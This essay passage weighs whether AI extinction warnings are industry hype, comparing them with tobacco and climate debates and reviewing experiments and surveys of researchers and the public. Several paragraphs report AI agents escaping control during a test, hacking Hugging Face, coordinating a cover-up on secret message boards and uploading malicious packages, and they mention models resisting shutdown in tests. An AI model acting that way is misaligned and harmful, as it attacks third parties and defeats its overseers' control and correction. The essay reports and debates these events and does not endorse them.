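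The chronology doesn't support the argument very well. ChatGPT came out between the earlier documents and the speech, and changed what many officials expected of AI. The EU then adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules for present uses such as hiring software and extra duties for the makers of the most capable models. The Commission did not formally propose delaying large parts of the Act until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. If executives meant to distract European legislators from present harms, any effect was slow to appear.

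Kayser-Bril cites no document that shows a plan, and thinks opportunism more likely than a secret meeting. On this account, executives saw how well the story of existential risk worked and kept promoting it. The essay's one precedent for a deliberate trick is Elon Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a proposed system for moving passengers in capsules. Kayser-Bril says Musk did this to thwart California's plans for a high-speed railway. But California began building the railway in 2015, and the episode is weak evidence about what Amodei or Hassabis believes.

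Tobacco executives denied a danger they knew about. If AI companies have reversed that method, a damning document would show that their executives privately thought the danger they announced was small or imaginary. The private records that have come out so far, including the emails of OpenAI's founders, mostly show people who were afraid. If executives do sound calmer in public than in private, as Coxon reports, they are understating a danger they believe in, as the tobacco companies did.

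Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. But fear of nuclear power may have helped oil companies. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that they worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. This precedent fits the capture claim better than tobacco does, because a company that warns about open or Chinese models is also making people afraid of its competitors' products. The essay itself uses the example to argue that exaggerated fears of AI lead to harmful regulation.

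### Company money in universities

In the Whitecoat Project, Philip Morris sought European scientists with no previous ties to tobacco who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper by Abdalla and Abdalla named after this effort, examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding could be determined, 19 (58%) had at some point received grants or awards from large technology companies. The number rose to 32 when the paper also counted professors who had worked for such a company or whose graduate studies one had paid for.

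The direct grants are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. Of all 83 AI professors whose funding was known, 48 had received such grants, also 58%. The companies may have been funding AI research in general.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that dependence on a funder changes which questions researchers ask, whatever the funder intends. They do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, which they say they could not prove without internal papers like those released through tobacco lawsuits. Google has used a similar principle in its own defense, questioning critical research because its rival Oracle had funded the group behind it.

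Critics of extinction warnings have reason to be careful with this study, which covers papers from 2015 to early 2020 on subjects such as fairness and the social effects of AI. The funded professors were therefore studying the harms that the warnings supposedly distract from. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) even used the tobacco comparison to complain that academics with company ties showed little regard for potential catastrophe. Three years later the magazine published Seymour's essay, which treats talk of catastrophe as a sales pitch.

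A newer study compares the AI industry's political influence with that of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Researchers from four universities analysed 100 news articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and identified 27 patterns of influence, according to TUN's *Study: Big AI Uses Big Tobacco Tactics to Shape Regulation*. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and AI companies' hiring of former policymakers. Most large industries lobby and hire former officials, so the AI industry's resemblance to tobacco is real but not very specific. The most damning part of the tobacco case was what executives privately knew, and news articles rarely reveal that.

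### Doubt about the danger

Risk advocates can turn the tobacco comparison against people who call the warnings hype. In a 2018 paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Seth Baum considered whether companies might one day manufacture doubt about AI risk, as others had done with smoking and climate change. The paper takes no side on whether superintelligence is dangerous. Baum defines politicised scepticism as doubt expressed in public for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. He found only hints of it at the time. Some academics seemed to fear that grand predictions would end in disappointment and cut their field's funding, as in the 1970s. Some executives, including Zuckerberg, had a commercial reason to play down the risks of software.

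Baum thought that manufactured doubt could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best are also the people who build it, whereas the agronomists who grew tobacco were not the ones studying cancer. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so the uncertainty would last. Some AI companies also run the websites where people get information. But Baum also anticipated Kayser-Bril's accusation, noting that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

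In 2018 the sceptics ran no advertising campaigns. The industry's super PACs and paid influencers now do, but they campaign against regulation, which a person can oppose while believing in the danger. Greg Brockman helped to fund the super PAC Leading the Future and later joined Altman in calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. A critic could compare him to a tobacco executive who paid to reassure the public while privately worrying, but Brockman stated his concern publicly.

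In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) likens demands for proof of AI's dangers to those once made about tobacco. Politicians who insist on solid evidence before they regulate AI may wait a long time, because companies do much of the safety research and have become more secretive about the results. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Taken literally, Green's statement would justify acting on any alarm. Hiscott's proposals are more modest, such as independent research institutes and a duty to document risky behaviour by models, and they would produce some of the missing evidence. Hiscott also concedes that the analogy has limits, since some AI leaders stress the dangers of their own products.

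The essay reports that 97% of ethics faculty in the Grey Hoodie study had received money from big technology companies or had worked for them. That figure represents 32 of 33 professors and leaves out another 16 whose records were unclear. If they are included in the total, the documented share is 65%.

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) describes left-wing critics in the language of climate politics. In July OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another technology company. A month later, outside investigators revealed that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on secret message boards. Many progressives dismissed such reports, and Coxon's resignation, as marketing. Futrelle complained that nobody had explained how a departing employee's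 attack on a company could advertise it.

"Denier" is a poor description of these critics' politics. Climate deniers mostly wanted less regulation, whereas many left-wing critics of AI companies want more. The Nation had also sided with the critics before, in an article that compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about sums. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes that article as typical of left-wing magazines.

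OpenAI's conduct only partly resembles that of the tobacco companies. Its first account made the Hugging Face attack look much smaller than it was. It also described a later raid on RubyGems, a repository of shared software, as "benign", although researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages. But OpenAI brought in the investigators who revealed the scale of the first attack, whereas cigarette companies chose researchers who would not find anything.

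### Climate doom and AI doom

Some conservative writers argue that alarm about AI copies alarm about climate change, which they also consider false. Dossier calls AI doomerism "the climate template". On this account, activists predict a catastrophe and demand sweeping government action, and when the date passes they choose a new one and keep the demand. Most of the article's evidence concerns jobs. It contrasts a Senate report that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade with the Yale Budget Lab's finding of no major disruption to the labour market. The decade has hardly begun, so that finding cannot yet refute the forecast, and employment figures have no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

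Dossier also complains that nobody can refute the alarmists, because they treat a disaster as proof and its absence as a delay. That is a reasonable worry about extinction warnings. Risk advocates can answer it by making near-term predictions, such as Amodei's that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Readers can check that prediction, although the words "might be able to" make it easy to defend even if no takeover happens.

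In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) sees circumstantial evidence that somebody planned the September panic in advance but concedes that "there is no direct proof". A follow-up, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, calls the alarm a bid to create an industry cartel but also lists dangers that Strom considers real, such as the use of AI to control information. In *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All*, Queen (2026) places AI in a longer cycle of technological panics.

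Such lists tend to leave out warnings that people acted on. Little went wrong when computer clocks reached the year 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing software, and people still argue about how much the repairs helped. The ozone hole is a clearer case. Scientists warned about it, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer is now recovering. A list of past predictions also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would survive to record it.

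In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues more narrowly that rushed regulation is bad regulation. Covid killed millions of people, so the comparison can suggest that governments overreact to threats, but not that the threat is imaginary. Lind thinks AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so existing laws can deal with it if they are changed somewhat. This approach suits a faulty medical program but is harder to apply to agents that escape during a test, before anyone has put them to a particular use.

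Other writers in conservative magazines take the danger more seriously. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, urges Americans not to let polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about AI. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) accepts that climate change is real and will cost trillions, but ranks AI as the greater danger. It also reverses the industry-interest critique, arguing that AI executives have "every commercial reason to say something soothing" but can't bring themselves to do so.

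The article exaggerates what its figures show, though. It points out that climatologists have never put the odds of human extinction by 2040 at 25%, and implies that AI developers have. The 25% it quotes from Amodei is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes much more than extinction, and the estimate has no date.

### Where the comparisons break

| | Tobacco and climate denial | "AI companies sell danger to hide present harm" | "Doubters of AI risk copy the tobacco companies" | "AI alarm repeats climate alarm" |
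|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | Strong evidence of the harm | Good for present harms; extinction is a forecast | Good for escaped agents; extinction is a forecast | Measured warming, against a forecast about AI |
| Expert agreement | Broad | Divided on extinction | Divided on extinction | Broad on warming, divided on AI |
| Internal documents | Many, some released in lawsuits | None showing a plan | None showing that doubters privately believe in the danger | None showing that anyone staged the alarm |
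| Who pays | Companies and conservative foundations | Mostly philanthropists; Anthropic funds some campaigns | Investors and executives fund campaigns against regulation, but many doubters have no known industry ties | Philanthropists fund much of the AI warning effort |
| Policy wanted | Less regulation | Regulation of existing systems | Usually stricter regulation of AI | Existing law, or no new restrictions |

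In the last row, the first column gives the aims of the tobacco companies and climate deniers, and the other columns give the aims of the people making the comparison.

The biggest difference between climate science and the debate over AI extinction is the evidence. Thermometers have recorded more than 1°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, and a simple laboratory experiment can show that carbon dioxide traps heat. In 2004 Oreskes reported in *Science* that scientists did not significantly disagree about whether humans were warming the planet. Forecasts of AI extinction depend on how machines more intelligent than today's would behave. Baum doubted that scholars would converge on this question as they had on climate, because nobody understands intelligence as well as physicists understand heat. AI researchers remain divided, although over half of those in a 2024 survey that Alexander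 cites gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Few climate scientists predict human extinction, and it is not part of what they agree on. A fair comparison would therefore match measured warming with recorded AI behaviour, and forecasts of extinction from climate change with forecasts of extinction from AI. Denying that the Hugging Face attack happened does resemble climate denial, but a person who accepts that it happened and doubts that AI will kill everyone is more like a climate scientist who expects terrible floods and heatwaves but not human extinction.

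Dossier's comparison depends on the false premise that climate alarm was baseless. Arctic summer ice has shrunk greatly since continuous satellite records began in 1979, although some forecasters predicted an ice-free Arctic in years when ice remained.

The division among experts also makes Kayser-Bril's charge harder to prove. Tobacco executives who called cigarettes safe were contradicting strong evidence, but an AI executive who warns of extinction is taking one side of an open question. To show deception, critics would need evidence of what that executive privately believes. Musk's legal fight with OpenAI has already made some emails public, and shareholders who sue Anthropic over its prospectus might obtain more. A memo calling extinction a useful story would support Kayser-Bril, while a frightening test result that a company had concealed would support Futrelle.

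## Experiments on distraction and surveys of AI researchers

Researchers can test two parts of the industry-interest critique without seeing private documents. If extinction warnings distract people from the harm that AI already does, people who have just read a warning should care less about that harm. If the warnings mainly reflect AI companies' interests, AI researchers with no stake in those companies should be much less worried about extinction than researchers who have a stake.

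### Reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first prediction in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not later pick whichever result looked best.

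One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group saw headlines about immediate dangers, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

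The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. These p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
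| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

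If extinction warnings distracted people, the numbers for immediate harm should be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in May that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June. A rough calculation from the June figures gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The February results supported the opposite idea, that fear of extinction makes people more worried about AI in general, but the June results supported it less.

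Regardless of which headlines they had read, the June participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. People who give human extinction roughly the same score as misinformation or lost jobs are probably not using the scale very literally, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

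The experiment also can't show the effect of three years of news coverage. The control group had lived through the warnings of 2023 too, so Hoes and Gilardi measured only the effect of five more headlines. Their participants were volunteers on a survey website who answered soon after reading. Ratings also don't force people to choose between harms, because someone can give every harm a nine. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the harms and to support a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

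Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones, which is a fair description of the result. The forum essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the experiment can establish that only for newspaper readers.

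### Legislators' time and research money

Ryan Calo's version of the distraction argument was about policy, and the experiment does little to weaken it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as people, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention, expertise and funding. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms harder to see.

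A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at once. If a committee has ten days for AI and spends three on extinction, it has seven left for discrimination, fraud and other issues. But it might have set aside only five days for AI if extinction warnings hadn't made the subject seem urgent. The division of days alone doesn't show whether the warnings reduced or increased the time available for other issues.

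*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, points out that the question of AI extinction had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. But the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the Lords' view, argues that both sides of this debate neglect poorer countries such as Kenya, where misinformation wars began before chatbots were in use.

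Kayser-Bril uses a timeline of official texts to argue that the agenda changed in 2023, but the early part of the timeline is less clear than it looks. At least some officials had heard the extinction warning seven years before von der Leyen's speech. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape control and people might die out. It concluded that such long-term fears should have little influence on current policy.

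The EU's AI Act is a better test, because negotiators were still writing it when the warnings came. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classed software for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing as high-risk. Negotiators kept those categories in the deal they reached in December 2023, three months after the speech. Developers of high-risk systems still had to check their training data for bias, and deepfakes still needed labels. The final law also added bans to the 2021 proposal, including ones on most software that claims to read the emotions of workers or pupils and on scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

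Critics can point to concessions in the final text of the Act, which lets police use live facial recognition in some circumstances and lets developers argue that a system in a high-risk category is not actually risky. But governments had wanted those police powers since well before 2023. The best-known attempt to weaken the Act in autumn 2023 came from France, Germany and Italy, and targeted the rules for general-purpose models rather than those on discrimination. If extinction warnings were meant to protect companies from the Act, they were not very effective, since it kept most of its original contents.

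Later events fit the critique somewhat better. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which cover present harms like biased hiring, whereas the duties on general-purpose models had begun to apply that August. However, the Commission justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the burden on European business, and did not argue that officials should focus on extinction instead.

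The claim that extinction warnings divert research money is harder to check. Critics would need to find funders who cut support for research on bias or labour after they began funding work on extinction risk. If donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have spent that money on pandemics or malaria rather than on research into AI bias. Diversion is more plausible at universities and government agencies, because their AI budgets have to cover both subjects.

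### Asking researchers for a probability

Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside depends largely on one series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The latest results appeared in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Alexander, over half of the 1,580 gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and that most of them were academics with no company affiliation.

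Grace has described the method in most detail for the 2023 round and says the other rounds were very similar. She and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of five large conferences or in one journal. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no risks. They offered each person about $50 and sent many reminders, and 2,778 people took part.

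The wording of the questions made some difference. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. When the question was about future AI advances in general, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 41% when the question specified the next 100 years, and 51% when it specified human failure to control AI as the cause. They also asked all respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

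These answers are not quite consistent, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but other questions in the survey produced much larger gaps. Respondents as a group expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but did not expect them to be able to do every job until 2116. A job is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues report this gap and say they don't know what explains it. Since the forecasts differ by 69 years depending on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, the respondents probably don't have a precise idea of the probability of extinction either.

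The median answer is 5% for most versions of the question, but answers vary widely. Most respondents (68%) thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. More than half of those asked also thought that other people's fears about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. A typical respondent is therefore not a campaigner, since they expect AI to turn out well and think the public is confused about it. But they still see a higher chance of disaster than airline passengers would accept.

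### Who answered

The most common criticism of these surveys is their low response rate. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers and 738 replied, or 17%. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. After the 2023 survey, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed those headlines.

The survey's result could change greatly depending on the views of the people who didn't answer. If 15% of researchers reply and 47% of those give extinction at least a 10% chance, that group is 7% of everyone invited. The true share could then be anywhere from 7%, if none of the others agree, to 92%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires some evidence that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

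Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts gives several pieces of such evidence. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end of the survey, so few people can have quit because it asked about extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents could have been committed risk advocates. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median probability as everyone else, 5%. The median was at least 5% both for researchers in universities and for those in industry.

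This is a good defence of the 5% median. It is a less complete defence of the claim that about half of researchers see a 10% chance, because a moderate bias could change that share a lot without moving the median. The evidence on industry and universities is the most relevant to motive. If working for a company made researchers exaggerate the danger, academics should have given much lower answers.

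Some critics suspect AI Impacts of trying to please its funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then reintroduce it. The first point is weaker, since money may be easy to find because some donors care so much about extinction.

Superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events, were far less worried than the researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others in which 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The superforecasters had relevant skill and no product to sell or field to promote. But they were judging literal extinction, which is narrower than permanent disempowerment, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events without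 precedent. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

### Asking researchers what worries them

A survey that mentions extinction may prompt people to name it as a worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided this by asking an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs.

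The 3% figure is a little too low as a measure of fear about losing control. O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted answers about alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), general safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding all of these to the 3% for existential risk still gives a small minority, 12% at most and less if some answers fell into two categories.

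O'Donovan's survey also had a lower response rate than the one people criticise in Grace's survey. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%, but this counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, and the replies they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Neither team is entirely neutral. Grace works at an organisation that studies existential risk, and O'Donovan's group at University College London studies responsible innovation and argues that policymakers should concentrate on present harms.

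The two surveys measure different things, though, so they don't contradict each other. Someone who thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 10% chance of ending civilisation may well write "misinformation" in the blank. Grace's own respondents answered in a similar way in 2023, when 86% said false information such as deepfakes deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

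Both sides of the public argument therefore tend to misuse the evidence. Most researchers worry more about other things than extinction, though some warnings might suggest otherwise. But concern about extinction isn't limited to a few executives, since roughly half of the researchers who responded to Grace's survey put the chance of it at 10% or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers in firms with those elsewhere. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). If the sales-pitch argument applied to ordinary staff, the results should have been the reverse, but the argument is mainly about executives, and most AI firms are not frontier companies. Researchers' beliefs about the technology mattered more than where they worked. Among those who thought AGI inevitable,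 5% worried most about extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

Other surveys also found scattered concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of the experts, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The five-year limit probably reduced votes for risks like extinction, which many experts expect later if at all.

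All these answers predate the events of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 39% preferred faster progress. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

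### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's best-known examples of independent experts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only from May 2023, when he resigned from Google, which had bought his start-up ten years earlier. He has since put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Leaving a job in order to speak freely is good evidence of sincerity, though Hinton was 75 and had less to lose than a young employee with unsold Anthropic shares.

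Bengio has spent his career at the University of Montreal. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn. This gives him an interest in people taking the danger seriously, but he had already been warning about it for two years. Pride is another possible motive for both men, since an inventor may like to think that his invention could change or end the world. But it is not a very good explanation, because LeCun helped invent the same thing and reached the opposite conclusion.

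Some of the people who look independent have changed jobs. Alexander's list includes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research non-profit and long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano said in September that "most people could die" and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit. He formed his worries outside the company, but he is no longer independent of it.

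LeCun, the most prominent sceptic, has worked in the industry throughout the dispute. He was at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 until late 2025. Meta gave away many of its models, and strict safety rules could have stopped it from doing so. He now runs a company developing an alternative to large language models, which he regards as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. His argument that today's chatbots can't become dangerous superintelligences therefore also gives investors a reason to back a different technology. But he made this argument years before he founded the company, just as Amodei warned of superintelligence before founding Anthropic, so in both cases the belief probably helped to create the business interest.

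In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because of evolution, and that an intelligent machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Risk advocates reply that even without that drive, a capable system might seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. The reports of models resisting shutdown in tests give this reply some support, but resisting shutdown in a test is far short of a takeover.

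Two other sceptics have no comparable business interest. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" with Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt even excellent inventions slowly, and they think people will have time to build defences. They have also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count, no accepted theory to calculate from, and no way to tell which forecasters are good at it. This objection applies equally to Grace's 5% and to a sceptic's 0.1%.

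Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to know when following an instruction literally would cause a disaster its makers did not want. The usual reply is that a machine could understand its makers' wishes without sharing them, as a con artist understands his victims. Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023. About two-thirds of the audience believed in the existential threat before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

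Narayanan and Mitchell have written popular books that question exaggerated claims about AI, so they have reputations to protect, as do Hinton and Bengio. These interests are modest compared with a share in Anthropic or in LeCun's company, AMI Labs. By the reasoning of the likelihood-ratio example, their testimony is stronger evidence than an executive's. But even without the people who have the largest financial interests, serious experts disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, and examining their motives more closely won't settle the disagreement.

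Academics are not fully independent of the industry either. The Grey Hoodie study found that many AI professors have received money from large technology companies. The surveys remove much of the financial motive for the warnings, but they don't remove the selection effect, because people who think AI is unimportant rarely make a career of studying it.

### What the public fears

Polls show that the public is uneasy about AI for many reasons. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded the question differently, which accounts for at least some of the range. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in the polls that gave results by party. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in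 September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were hopeful about its use in science and concerned about jobs.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey that asked 1,770 American adults directly about extinction in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. In it, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control. The public seems much more frightened than the researchers, whose median answer was 5%. But people can choose "somewhat likely" without much conviction, and 85% of the chatbot users in the same survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

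When people choose their concerns about AI from a list, they pick more immediate dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups had the same three main concerns: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service. The public was surveyed between July and October 2023, just after the one-sentence statement had put human extinction on the front pages.

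The American polls from September 2026 came after a much louder round of warnings. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers, and that about eight in ten wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that concern about jobs was bipartisan and that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Most Americans still wanted the government to protect workers after a month in which researchers talked openly about the death of everyone on Earth, though a single poll can't show whether concern about jobs would have been even higher without the warnings.
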